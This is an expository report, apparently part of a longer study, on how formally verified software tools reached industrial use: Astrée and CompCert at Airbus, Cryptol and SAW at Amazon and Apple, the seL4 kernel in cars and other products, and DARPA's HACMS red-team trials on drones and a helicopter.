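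Airbus did not trust the compiler to optimize its most critical software. *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software* (Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues, 2012) explains that for level A software the company switched off the compiler's optimizations, which make programs faster by rearranging them. Each symbol in a block diagram then always produced the same few patterns of machine code, which engineers could verify thoroughly. But the software ran more slowly, on computers with tight time limits. A proof that the compiler is correct lets a manufacturer turn optimization back on. In 2018 Airbus was transferring CompCert to operational projects, and expected it to remove the need to trace level A source code to its compiled form.

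Whenever someone found a new bug in its old compiler, MTU, a German maker of emergency diesel generators for nuclear power plants, had to assess the effect and sometimes change its code and review checklists. Once the compiler's supplier ended standard support, MTU could pay the supplier to check whether later bugs affected the old version, or pay to qualify a new version. Kästner and colleagues, who included MTU staff and CompCert's vendor, describe how MTU switched to CompCert and used its proof to gain certification credit under a nuclear standard.

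### The handover to AbsInt

In 2007, Delmas and Souyris warned that any change to an Airbus program could bring the false alarms back, so the supplier would have to keep adapting Astrée. They wrote that Airbus needed an industrial version with lasting support before operational teams could rely on the tool, and that a university laboratory was poorly placed to provide one.

AbsInt, a company in Saarbrücken, Germany, took over that role. It already supplied Airbus with tools for bounding execution time and memory use, so it knew the customer and the certification process. It licensed Astrée from CNRS and the École Normale Supérieure, and has offered it since December 2009, according to their project page. AbsInt has sold CompCert since 2015 and hosts its official source code, which is free for noncommercial use. Wikipedia lists AbsInt as CompCert's developer and dates version 3.15 to December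 2024. Paying customers therefore help fund maintenance, which research grants rarely cover.

Researchers kept working on Astrée and CompCert after AbsInt became the vendor. French public money supported AstréeA, a version of Astrée for programs that run several tasks at once, and Airbus took part in the project (ANR's *INS*). A group in Grenoble maintains Chamois-CompCert, a variant with more optimizations. These projects give academics new results to publish while AbsInt handles releases and support.

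The best recent evidence of CompCert's use comes from Framatome, a French nuclear company. Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, describe CompCert as part of the toolchain for the company's reactor protection systems. They also found that CompCert handled the many small memory copies in Framatome's generated code inefficiently. Improvements to Chamois-CompCert and to the code generator made the affected functions 1.9 times as fast on average, but Framatome had not yet put these changes into its product. Berard and Kreckel state that certified compilation does not replace testing of the complete system.

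Current users of Astrée are harder to confirm. AbsInt names Airbus, the European Space Agency and Helbako, a German car-parts supplier. AbsInt's reseller Indes adds Bosch Automotive Steering in *Astrée Sound Static code Analyzer*. Neither list is dated, so they are better evidence of past adoption than of use in 2025 or 2026.

### Narrow code and a rich buyer

A skeptic could argue that few other industries could repeat these successes. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) states that Astrée accepts a large class of C programs but "cannot analyze most of them precisely and efficiently." Similarly, when developers adapted seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, to compile with CompCert, the resulting code was too slow (*Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021)). Airbus was also an unusual customer.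 It could supply representative code and assign engineers to work with the researchers for years. Verification made up about 70% of its avionics software development costs, so even a modest improvement was valuable.

Similar code exists outside aviation. Berard and Kreckel note that nuclear standards also rule out recursion and requests for extra memory in the most critical functions, and their engineers draw block diagrams much like Airbus's. In 2008 Astrée analyzed a version of the docking software for a European cargo spacecraft. By 2018 Airbus considered it mature enough for a large set of programs that run several tasks at once, well outside the original family. The researchers' approach of choosing one family of programs and removing its false alarms one cause at a time can therefore extend to other kinds of program.

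Even so, nearly all the named users build machines whose failure could kill people, and most of them answer to a regulator. Their experience does not show that an ordinary software company would pay for the same work. AI may make that work cheaper. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents ported CompCert, including its proofs, to another proof assistant in six weeks. Porting an existing proof is easier than writing a new one, but if agents can also adapt tools to new kinds of code, a customer may no longer need to spend as much money or time as Airbus did.

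## Cryptol and SAW at Amazon Web Services

In 2015, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, began proving that the cryptographic code protecting its customers' data was correct, though no regulator required it to. It used two tools from Galois, a company in Oregon. Cryptol is a language for writing precise specifications of cryptographic algorithms. The Software Analysis Workbench (SAW) proves that a program computes what a Cryptol specification describes.

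### From the NSA to the cloud

Cryptol came out of work for the National Security Agency. In the late 1990s John Launchbury, a professor at the Oregon Graduate Institute, helped the agency model a programmable cryptography chip. According to Galois's published company history, a government contact then asked him for a language for specifying cryptographic algorithms. Launchbury hesitated, because university projects that tried to serve both publication and users had produced "neither great research nor a good product." In 1999 he founded Galois to do the work, and Cryptol was its first contract.

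Launchbury later heard that hundreds of people in the government were using Cryptol. Galois and the government released it as open source in 2014. By then Galois also wanted to check ordinary software against Cryptol specifications, so it built SAW.

Amazon became a customer about 16 years after the first contract, a much longer wait than most research programs can support. Cryptol probably survived that long because the government that paid for the language also employed cryptographers who used it. Launchbury recalls that after Amazon adopted the tools, federal agencies asked why they weren't using them too.

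### How SAW compares code with a specification

SHA-384, a standard algorithm that turns a message into a 384-bit fingerprint, includes a small step that makes a good example. The step takes a 64-bit number x, makes three rotated copies and combines them. Rotating right by one place moves the last bit to the front, so 0011 becomes 1001. The combining operation, XOR, gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. In Cryptol the step is a single line, with `>>>` for rotation and `^` for XOR:

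`S0 x = (x >>> 28) ^ (x >>> 34) ^ (x >>> 39)`

Amazon's code reaches the same result by a faster route. Boston, Breese and colleagues, in *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, describe how SAW handles it. SAW runs the code with an unknown x in place of a number and records a formula for the result, a technique called symbolic execution. After some simplification, the formulas are:

| Instruction | Result so far |
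|---|---|
| Rotate x by 5 | x >>> 5 |
| XOR with x | x ^ (x >>> 5) |
| Rotate by 6 | (x >>> 6) ^ (x >>> 11) |
| XOR with x | x ^ (x >>> 6) ^ (x >>> 11) |
| Rotate by 28 | (x >>> 28) ^ (x >>> 34) ^ (x >>> 39) |

SAW then uses a solver to search for an x for which the code and the specification differ. No such x exists, so the code is correct for all 2⁶⁴ inputs. If the programmer had rotated by 7 instead of 6 in the third instruction, the solver would have returned a counterexample such as x = 1.

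The solver can prove this step on its own but fails when the step is part of the whole algorithm. Engineers therefore prove such equivalences separately and give them to SAW as rewriting rules, in this case one that replaces the complicated formula with the name S0. The SHA-384 proof needed about 30 of these rules, and choosing them was among the hardest parts of the work.

SAW handles larger programs by starting with the smallest functions. Once it has proved a function correct, it substitutes that function's short Cryptol specification wherever other code calls it. It also checks every memory access as it builds the formulas, so it catches errors such as writing past the end of an array.

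SAW's main restriction is that it normally works through loops one pass at a time, so each proof covers only one size of input. A proof for 64-byte messages and 64-byte keys still replaces a 309-digit number of tests, according to Galois' *Verifying s2n HMAC with SAW*. But a 65-byte message needs another proof, or a separate argument that the size makes no difference.

### The s2n proofs

Amazon first applied SAW to s2n, its implementation of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. Amazon had written s2n in fewer than 10,000 lines as a compact alternative to older code. Engineers from Galois and Amazon verified its random-number generator, the "handshake" in which two computers set up a secure connection, and HMAC, which attaches a code to each message so that the recipient can detect tampering.

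The proofs for HMAC and the random-number generator took about three months of work each, and the handshake proof took eight, partly because Galois had to extend SAW. The handshake proof exposed a bug, which Amazon fixed. The HMAC code was only 166 lines long, according to Galois' *Specifying HMAC in Cryptol*. That is two to three lines per working day, no faster than specialists verified the Encrypted Packet Interface for the US government decades earlier. But the three months included learning the algorithm, writing the specification and connecting the proof to Amazon's systems.

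SAW's advantage came afterward, when the code changed. In November 2016 Amazon added the proofs to its continuous integration system, which automatically builds and checks software each time someone changes it. The HMAC proof covered 108 combinations of hash function, key size and message size, and ran in about ten minutes. Over roughly the first year the proofs ran 956 times, and engineers had to repair them by hand three times. Each repair was ready before colleagues had finished reviewing the code change that required it.

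The proofs kept working as the code changed because SAW checks what the code computes, regardless of how it is arranged. A developer could reorganize a function or add a field for logging without changing the proof. The engineers also ran the proofs on deliberately broken versions of s2n to confirm that SAW still caught mistakes.

### AWS-LC and the cost of upkeep

AWS-LC, Amazon's general cryptographic library, was harder to verify. It descends from OpenSSL, whose programmers had spent years optimizing the code without considering how to prove it correct. Much of the library is written in assembly code. In 2021 Boston and colleagues reported proofs for two of its algorithms, SHA-384 and the encryption method AES-256-GCM. A core team of four engineers spent about nine person-months on the work, which included improving SAW. The specifications took about 600 lines and the proof scripts about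 1,300.

The team did not ask Amazon to change any code. Software teams are reluctant to alter cryptographic code that has passed years of testing, even to replace it with a verified version. Leaving Amazon's code unchanged also preserved its certification under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic products.

By 2024 the proofs also covered digital signatures and key exchange. *Formal Verification of AWS-LibCrypto* (Peng, 2024) reports that Amazon accepted changes to AWS-LC only after all the proofs had passed, a check that took about 30 minutes. In 2023, about 16 of 616 proposed changes (2.6%) required fixes to the proofs. Galois similarly says the process was automatic 98% of the time. Both figures make upkeep look easier than it is, because many of the proposed changes probably did not touch verified code.

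Amazon also gained speed. Its engineers wrote s2n-bignum, a new library of assembly routines for arithmetic on very large numbers, and proved the routines correct with the proof assistant HOL Light. Peng reports that they made RSA signatures 30% to 80% faster on one of Amazon's own processors, and says that proof allowed "fearless performance optimization." Airbus wanted CompCert for a similar reason, but extra speed is worth more to a cloud company because its servers do cryptographic work for every packet of data they send or receive.

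The proofs cover only part of the library. *aws lc verification*, Amazon Web Services' guide to the proofs, lists more than 20 caveats. For example, the AES-GCM proof applies only to data in whole 16-byte blocks, and the engineers had to stop the compiler from merging certain functions because SAW could not handle the result. In 2026 the security company AISLE found flaws in AWS-LC and s2n, including one in AES-CCM, an encryption method not on the guide's list of verified algorithms.

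Such gaps are common. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities that went undetected in two other cryptographic libraries despite formal verification, four of them in the specifications and proofs themselves. Kobeissi found the same types of failure at Amazon, but the projects differed considerably in how well they documented their limits and whether they reran their proofs automatically.

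### SAW's position in 2025 and 2026

Dodds, who worked on these projects at Galois, warned in *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (2022) that engineers would probably disable a proof that blocked a release without good reason, and noted that some small code changes still require large changes to a proof.

The s2n HMAC proof broke in early 2025, more than eight years after it went into service. It depended on exactly how an old OpenSSL interface laid out its data in memory, and Amazon's developers replaced that interface. In *EVP hashing broken the HMAC SAW proof*, lrstewart gave the team the option of either updating the proof or no longer using Amazon's own HMAC code. The issue was still open that April. A code change in February, *refactor* (2025), added a comment that s2n should ideally switch to an HMAC from an outside library. The new comment called Amazon's version "custom,"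 whereas an earlier one had called it "formally verified."

Work on the AWS-LC proofs seems to have slowed too. In April 2026, the software index ecosyste.ms showed no updates to the proof repository for ten months. That could mean the code was stable and the proofs still passed.

Amazon has used other tools for much of its newer work, partly because SAW could not analyze code for 64-bit Arm processors such as Amazon's own Graviton chips. Amazon developed a separate tool for those processors. Its engineers also verify its newest algorithms, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, without SAW. Both are meant to resist quantum computers. In *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, Kostic and Chapman (2026) count 384 proofs with CBMC, a model checker that looks for memory and type errors in C. Another 63 proofs, in HOL Light, show that the assembly code computes the right answer and that its running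 time does not reveal secrets.

SAW gained another large user in Apple, which in May 2026 published proofs for the same two algorithms in corecrypto, the cryptographic library on more than 2.5 billion of its devices. Apple's engineers rewrote their C code in Cryptol by hand and used SAW to confirm that the two versions matched. SAW lacked the mathematics to connect the Cryptol version to the official standards, so the engineers translated it into Isabelle, a proof assistant Apple already used. The work caught a missing step that could have produced wrong results in rare cases, and Apple says its existing tests might never have revealed it. Microsoft instead verifies its own library with Lean, another proof assistant, according to its *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*.

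At Amazon, SAW reached routine production, step 5 on the scale of outcomes. Step 6 is harder to judge because the US government still uses SAW, so there is no clear date when the first sponsor left.

### The tool or its experts

Cryptography suited this kind of proof unusually well. The algorithms are short, and public standards define the right answer, as they do for division on a chip. The standards also change slowly: the one for HMAC had been revised only once since 2002, and the revision didn't change what the algorithm computes. A mistake could expose the data of millions of customers. Banks, drug companies and government agencies were moving their systems to AWS, and proofs gave Amazon something concrete to show them.

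Those conditions made proof attractive, but they do not explain why SAW succeeded where other tools had not. Of several earlier attempts to verify s2n, some needed too much help from developers whenever the code changed, and fully automatic model checkers could not handle the code. Because the code and the customer were the same, SAW's combination of automation and manual guidance probably mattered. Apple also rejected several other tools before settling on its approach.

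But SAW projects still depended on Galois, the company that made the tool. The HMAC proof script (*verify_HMAC.saw*) lists Tomb, Collins and Dodds as authors, all with Galois addresses. Dodds writes that almost every SAW project had required Galois to extend the tool, and calls this "inherently nonscalable." Boston and colleagues credit a team that had worked together for four years and say that no single technical breakthrough made their proofs possible. Even Apple, with long experience of formal methods, had Galois build the translator between Cryptol and Isabelle. Good engineers did not guarantee adoption, since Ivory, a programming language also from Galois, faded.

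Amazon also had its own specialists, in its Automated Reasoning Group, who could choose a different tool when SAW no longer suited the work. HOL Light's author, John Harrison, works at Amazon. CBMC has the further advantage that its proofs resemble ordinary tests. Tautschnig and Tuttle report that over four years of CBMC use at AWS, developers increasingly wrote their own specifications. Amazon's practice of proving critical code and rerunning the proofs has therefore outlasted its reliance on SAW, and a funder that counted only SAW's users would miss much of that result.

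AI is already reducing expert labor. Kostic and Chapman describe giving Claude Opus 4.6 the code and finished proof for part of ML-KEM, along with the corresponding ML-DSA code, and asking it for the ML-DSA proof. Claude wrote a draft, and an engineer corrected it with Claude's help. They finished the proof for one of ML-DSA's central calculations in two weeks. The proof for another part took a week, after the engineer let Claude run HOL Light directly. The ML-KEM version of that part had needed 2,800 lines of proof for 150 lines of code. Kostic and Chapman do not say how long the handwritten proofs took, so the time saved is unknown. Their next step was to have AI agents write proofs with no earlier example to follow.

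## seL4, from research kernel to products

Amazon and Airbus ran proof tools on their own code, whereas seL4 comes with a proof already done. It is an operating-system kernel, the core software that controls a computer's hardware, and researchers in Sydney finished proving its code correct on July 29, 2009. A company that builds a product on seL4 gets this proof without hiring anyone who can write one. The kernel survived the loss of its main Australian sponsor in 2021 and now runs in mass-produced cars. But most companies that have used it successfully relied on its creators or hired the creators' former students.

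### A kernel small enough to prove

In a conventional system such as Linux, the kernel includes device drivers, file systems and network software. All of it runs with full control of the machine, so a fault in one driver can expose everything else. Gernot Heiser leads Trustworthy Systems, the research group at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) that created seL4. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, estimates that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code and contain thousands of faults.

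A microkernel leaves out everything that can run as an ordinary program. Drivers, file systems and network software run outside it with limited privileges, and the kernel isolates them from each other. seL4 manages memory mappings, threads, processor time and messages between programs, and does little else. It has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, while a conventional kernel is typically about a thousand times as large.

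A program on seL4 can use an object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel, only if it holds a capability, a token that grants specific rights to that object. On a drone that runs a camera program and a flight controller, for example, the designer can give the camera program a capability for the radio link but none for the flight controller's memory. An attacker who takes over the camera program can then send false pictures, but the kernel will block any attempt to alter the flight controller. The security kernels of the 1970s were meant to provide much the same protection.

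The kernel's small size also makes proof practical. According to Heiser, verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work. Dividing software into independent modules can reduce that effort, but the parts of a minimal kernel depend heavily on one another.

### What the proof says

The original proof establishes functional correctness, which means that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. For example, the specification lets a program derive a new capability from one it holds, but only with the same rights or fewer. The proof shows that the C code never creates one with more rights, whatever a program requests. The specification also has no outcome in which the kernel crashes or writes past the end of an array, so the C code cannot do either.

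The team verified 8,500 lines of C with 200,000 lines of proof, most of it written by hand in a proof assistant. This took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable frameworks. That is about three lines of C per working day, similar to the pace on Amazon's HMAC code. seL4 was nearly as large as the kernel of Honeywell's SCOMP, for which the Orange Book had required a proof only of its design. *seL4 in Australia*, a 2020 history, describes the seL4 proof as the first to cover a complete operating-system kernel down to its source code.

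Correct code is of limited use if the specification permits something dangerous, so the researchers proved that the specification can enforce three security properties. Without permission, programs cannot change data (integrity) or learn it (confidentiality), and they cannot interfere with another program's access to resources (availability). Availability depends on an unusual design in which a program that creates a thread must supply some of its own memory for the kernel's records about that thread. The program therefore cannot use up other programs' memory.

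CompCert's developers guarded against compiler errors by verifying the compiler itself. The seL4 team instead kept GCC, a standard compiler, and built separate tools to prove that the machine code it produces matches the C code.

The proofs reached other processors gradually. In December 2021, Trustworthy Systems' *TS News* announced that the version for 64-bit RISC-V processors had proofs of functional correctness, binary correctness and all three security properties. The more widely used 64-bit Arm version did not have proofs of all the security properties until 2026, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. Another proof from 2026 covers the features that limit how much processor time each program can use. It holds for RISC-V, and engineers are still adapting it to Arm.

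The proofs assume that the hardware works as documented and that the boot code and a small amount of assembly code are correct. According to a list of caveats distributed with an older version of seL4, they also do not cover the management of caches, the fast memory that holds recently used data. The proofs do not rule out timing leaks, such as when one program learns a secret from how long another takes. They also apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, although most modern chips have several.

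Recent bug fixes were mostly in these gaps. Version 14.0.0 fixed a fault that could crash the kernel on some x86 (Intel-type) machines (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release*, 2025). The fault had existed since version 4.0.0 but affected only unverified configurations. Version 17.0.0, released in 2026, followed an audit of code outside the proofs, and the Foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the problems. Engineers found other faults while extending the proofs to new code (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release*, 2026). A product that runs on seL4 may therefore depend on unverified kernel code.

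### From NICTA to the seL4 Foundation

seL4's creators worked at NICTA, Australia's national research institute for information technology. In mid-2015 NICTA became part of Data61, the digital arm of the national science agency CSIRO, as Trustworthy Systems (2021) recounts. A US defense contractor also had a stake. The seL4 Foundation's *Key Principles*, a planning document, names General Dynamics Mission Systems and CSIRO as the kernel's owners. The code and proofs became open source on July 29, 2014, exactly five years after the team finished the original proof.

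DARPA was another major backer. Its HACMS program put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter, and two later programs, CASE and PROVERS, paid for further work, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Real-world engagement*.

In April 2020 Data61 set up the seL4 Foundation, a membership organization, to broaden support for the kernel. The Linux Foundation (2020), which hosts many open-source projects, agreed to house it. Under the plan, premium members would pay $100,000 a year and other companies $3,000 to $30,000, depending on their size. Data61's research group would have a permanent premium membership and three seats on the board. Another seat went to John Launchbury, the founder of Galois, who had managed HACMS at DARPA.

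Thirteen months later CSIRO dropped the research group. iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS* reported that staff would move to AI projects or lose their jobs. Less than two weeks earlier, CSIRO had announced $100 million for AI and four other growth areas. CSIRO told InnovationAus, a technology news site, that it had chosen AI because it could "drive better national benefit" there. It also called seL4 a mature technology that was "well supported" outside the agency.

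Heiser disputed this claim on a personal blog, calling it "stunning on so many levels" (microkerneldude, 2021). He agreed that seL4 was ready for real use but thought much research remained. He compared CSIRO's position to calling the combustion engine a solved problem once it could power a car. A former NICTA board member took the other side, telling InnovationAus that Australia should be more willing to let go of "sacred cow" research areas.

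UNSW gave the group six months of funding, according to iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline*, and the group was back at the university by July 2021. Leaders of the verification work founded Proofcraft, a company that sells proofs and commercial support. Its staff include Gerwin Klein, who led the original proof, and June Andronick, who had headed the group at Data61. Brookes reported in *China, Singapore line up for dumped CSIRO seL4 team* that the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and Singapore's research agency were understood to want the team.

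CSIRO was right that seL4 could continue without it. The kernel has since gained several major proofs and its first mass-market product. But other governments paid for much of this work. Heiser credits DARPA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) with supporting verification of the kernel. Germany's Cyberagentur funds proofs for multicore systems and for LionsOS, an operating system that Heiser's group builds on seL4. The agency signed the contracts for its verification program in January 2025 (Cyberagentur, 2025).

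The Foundation, now an independent Swiss association, has paid for some work itself, including an extension of the tools that check the machine code. Membership fees on the planned scale could hardly pay for many proofs as large as the original. Companies can use seL4 without paying, unlike Astrée, which AbsInt licenses for a fee.

### How far the deployments have gone

seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* labels its examples as technology demonstrations, commercial research or commercial products. The table places them on the scale of outcomes, together with two further cases from other sources.

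| Deployment | Kind of use | Step supported by public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| HACMS vehicles, and a drone that hackers failed to take over at the 2021 DEF CON convention | Demonstration paid for by DARPA | 3 |
| Collins Aerospace's mission software for military drones | Simulation in a DARPA program | 3 |
| Neutrality's Atoll, which separates customers' workloads in data centers | Product in development | 4 |
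| Kry10's operating system and DornerWorks' VM Composer | Products for building other seL4 systems, sales unknown | 4 |
| MEP's SureVoice Solid, a voice system for air-traffic and maritime controllers | Finished product, sales unknown | 5 |
| NIO's SkyOS-M | Part of mass-produced cars | 5 |

Kry10 and DornerWorks are hard to place because both also take government contracts for seL4 work. The kernel as a whole has reached step 6, since these companies still use it years after its original sponsor left. Other users are probably secret. Heiser says that national security systems run seL4 but names none. The NCSC began examining the kernel in 2016. Its talk at the 2026 seL4 Summit, the community's annual conference, was to give details of "several projects" to build products and systems on it.

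NIO, a Chinese maker of electric cars, has the only seL4 deployment with public evidence of large volumes. In an October 2024 talk, *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles*, Qu (2024) reported that over 600,000 vehicles had NIO's SkyOS software platform. But SkyOS is a family of systems, and slides from another NIO talk identify only SkyOS-M and a hypervisor, SkyOS-H, as based on seL4. SkyOS-M entered mass production in September 2024, in the ONVO L60, so most of the 600,000 vehicles must have used other members of the family, which NIO had been shipping since 2022.

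NIO's ONVO brand delivered its 10,000th car in November 2024 and its 100,000th in October 2025, according to Gasgoo's *NIO's ONVO surpasses 100,000 vehicles in cumulative deliveries* (2025). Heiser adds that NIO has put the seL4-based software into various refreshed models. So the number of cars with seL4 is probably above 100,000 by now, but none of these totals is a separate count of them.

NIO's use was also narrow at first. In 2024 SkyOS-M handled vehicle body control, which typically covers functions such as doors and lights. NIO was still planning to extend it to other parts of the car and get its core services certified for safety. Qu cites formal verification as one of seL4's strengths but does not specify which configuration the cars run. The Foundation considers the processor-time limits essential for uses such as cars, but Proofcraft did not finish the first correctness proof for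 them until 2026. If the L60 relies on those limits, NIO shipped it with kernel code whose proof was incomplete. The cars are therefore strong evidence that a manufacturer trusts the kernel, but weaker evidence that it depends on the proof.

Other adopters have not lasted. CSIRO (2020) described two of the Foundation's founding members, Ghost Locomotion and HENSOLDT Cyber, as "major adopters." Ghost, a Californian company later called Ghost Autonomy, was converting ordinary cars to drive themselves. It raised almost $220 million and closed in April 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Autonomous driving startup Ghost Autonomy gives up the ghost* (2024). Silicon Republic's *Automation start-up Ghost closes up shop despite OpenAI deal* (2024) reported that Ghost blamed the funding climate and the long investment that autonomous driving required. Its failure is therefore little evidence about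 seL4.

HENSOLDT Cyber's *Extended Trustworthiness through binary verification of seL4® microkernel on RISC-V® processor architecture* (2021) promoted the German company's secure operating system and a processor to go with it. Neither product appears among the Foundation's current examples, and it is unclear whether the company is still in business. The other two founding companies fared better. Riverside Research, a US national security nonprofit, bought Cog Systems in 2025 and continues its seL4 work, and DornerWorks helped sponsor the 2026 summit.

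### Why seL4 is hard to build on

seL4 comes without a file system, networking or device drivers. Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes" and says designing a good system on it takes expertise that is rare and slow to acquire.

NIO had the money to overcome this. Its team started in 2021 with two or three people and a prototype, and grew to about 40 during the two years of production work. The team had to write services for managing processes, memory, devices, files and networks, as well as standard programming interfaces and developer tools. Qu said a shortage of engineers who knew microkernels was still a problem.

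MIT Lincoln Laboratory was better prepared but ran into similar trouble when it moved NASA's widely used satellite software onto seL4. It expected an easy job because the software already had a layer designed to separate it from any particular operating system. The engineers report in seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025) that they had to create so much missing functionality that the project led to a new operating system, Magnetite.

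Heiser's group and others have responded with ready-made parts. Microkit, which grew out of a project to protect utilities from cyberattacks, is for systems whose structure is fixed in advance. The developer writes a file that lists the programs, the memory they may use and the channels between them, and Microkit sets up the capabilities. LionsOS adds drivers, networking and file access. A second-year student wrote its Ethernet driver for one common chip in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. Developers can also run an unmodified Linux driver in a virtual machine, where seL4 keeps the driver's faults from affecting the rest of the system.

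Companies that want more help can buy it. Kry10 sells a complete operating system based on seL4, Proofcraft sells verification, and DornerWorks offers engineering services and VM Composer, a drag-and-drop tool for designing systems made of virtual machines.

Heiser concludes that usability "used to be the biggest barrier" and that systems such as Kry10's and LionsOS have now addressed it. That judgment seems early, and it comes from the leader of the group that develops LionsOS. The seL4 website runs on LionsOS, and Heiser reports that other organizations are putting LionsOS into products. But a firewall that the group released in November 2025 had "only very limited functionality," according to Trustworthy Systems' *TS News* (2025), and the group still hoped to make it good enough for its own network.

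Talks in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) also describe unsolved problems. In one, a member of Heiser's group says that composing large systems in Microkit "becomes very difficult" and presents Acacia, a tool that generates the configuration files. According to another talk, the existing method of sharing one seL4 kernel among several processor cores can add about 50% overhead to critical operations. The group is developing an alternative that runs a separate kernel on each core.

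The Collins Aerospace trial is more encouraging. Collins ran its drone mission software unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4, and the system completed a simulated mission that the company had previously flown with several drones. A company using this approach does not have to rewrite its old software. But the approach only isolates that software, which may contain as many faults as before, and DARPA paid for the work. None of these reports measures how much time the new tools save.

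The clearest improvement is that the proofs now cover more computer boards. The original proofs depended on details such as the memory addresses of a board's devices, so even a simple change required a verification expert. When Proofcraft began its part of PROVERS in 2024, the proofs covered 5 of the 29 boards and other platforms that seL4 supported. Klein's team rewrote the proofs to treat many of these details as unknowns, much as SAW runs a program on an unknown input. By 2025 the share of Arm platforms with a verified kernel had risen from 13% to 90%, and at least one new platform needed no work from verification experts. These are Proofcraft's own figures, but anyone can download the proofs and check them by machine.

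Better tools may still not create a market. Martin Dehnel-Wild, Kry10's chief scientist, argued at a 2026 summit that the remaining obstacles to formal methods are "largely self-inflicted" and include over-promising and a habit of staying in the lab. Buyers' priorities matter too. A researcher from Germany's Fraunhofer institutes noted at the same summit that over 275 million cars use QNX, a commercial microkernel system. QNX has no proof comparable to seL4's, and Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in it, but most carmakers evidently accept evidence short of such a proof.

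Regulation could change that, as certification did for Airbus. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, sets security requirements for digital products. Andronick found that the draft standard for operating systems did not mention formal verification. A company using seL4 would still have had to produce weaker evidence, for example by running a source-code analyzer to look for memory errors that the proof already rules out. Andronick submitted three additions that recognize proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality. The drafting group had accepted all three by the 2026 summit, but the standard was not yet final.

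## HACMS: one demonstration, different fates for its tools

Years before seL4 reached production cars, it flew on a military helicopter in DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program, which ran from August 2012 to April 2017. Hackers who had easily broken into the original helicopter could not take over the rebuilt one. In 2023 DARPA gave HACMS its annual award for the program with the most impact after ten years. Engineers also used several newer tools on the same vehicles and against the same attackers, but those tools had far fewer users afterward. The demonstration alone therefore cannot explain which tools lasted.

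### A quadcopter and a helicopter

DARPA wanted a way to build vehicles whose software works correctly and meets safety and security requirements. Its program summary, *high assurance cyber military systems*, calls for a "clean-slate" approach in which tools generate code from formal specifications. The usual practice was to patch flaws after someone found them, which works poorly for machines whose software is hard to update.

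Two teams took part. According to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, the Air Team had $18 million and consisted of the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, Boeing, Galois, the University of Minnesota and seL4's creators. The research company HRL led the Ground Team, which worked on a small robot and a heavy Army truck.

Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), who managed the program, explain in *The HACMS program* that each team had two vehicles. All the researchers could examine the first, which for the Air Team was a hobbyist's quadcopter. Only Boeing's engineers had access to the second, the Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter. This meant that people who had not written the tools were using them while the developers still had money to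 help. Boeing's use of the tools counts only as step 3 on the scale of outcomes, because DARPA was paying for the work.

The helicopter had two main computers. One controlled its flight, and the other, the mission computer, communicated with the ground station and ran a camera. Boeing's original mission software was a single application of 87,000 lines running on Linux. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, give a simplified account of how Boeing rebuilt it:

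1. Boeing's engineers moved the whole application, with Linux, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This step added no security by itself.
2. They split the application among several virtual machines and allowed only narrow channels of communication between them.
3. They replaced the most critical parts with small new programs that ran directly on seL4. These handled communication, cryptography and mission management. The camera software stayed in its Linux virtual machine.
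4. They assessed the security of the whole system from its architecture and the evidence for each part.

Launchbury called this a "seismic retrofit," because it resembles strengthening a building against earthquakes without tearing it down.

### The red-team trials

DARPA hired a red team, specialists who attack a system to measure its security. The team had the source code and all the design documents, and Fisher adds in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that its members sat in on design meetings. The team tested the vehicles at the start and after each of three 18-month phases.

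| Trial | What the red team could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the program | Study and attack the original vehicles for six weeks | Took control of the quadcopter in flight and broke into the helicopter |
| End of Phase 1 | Attack the rebuilt quadcopter remotely for six weeks | Found no way in |
| End of Phase 2 | Attack both vehicles for six weeks, with full administrator rights inside the camera's Linux partition | Could destroy the camera software but could not leave the partition or disturb the flight |
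| Final helicopter flight, February 2017 | Attack from a malicious USB device and from the camera software | Compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight |

In the first trial, the red team connected to the flying quadcopter, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues) reports that the helicopter was compromised within an hour because of configuration and memory faults involving other companies' components. According to DARPA's case study, *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune.

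The Air Team then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. It proved that the new software was free of memory errors, discarded any command without valid authentication, and would eventually act on every valid command it received. The first rebuilt version lacked about a fifth of the original's ability to navigate by GPS. Boeing replaced part of the helicopter's mission software and later part of its flight-control software. The safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

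The Phase 2 trial was the most demanding because it began with the attacker already inside the system. Quanta Magazine (2016) dates the helicopter's part to the summer of 2015. During a flight, the red team also attacked the quadcopter from inside its camera partition and wrecked the camera software without affecting the controls.

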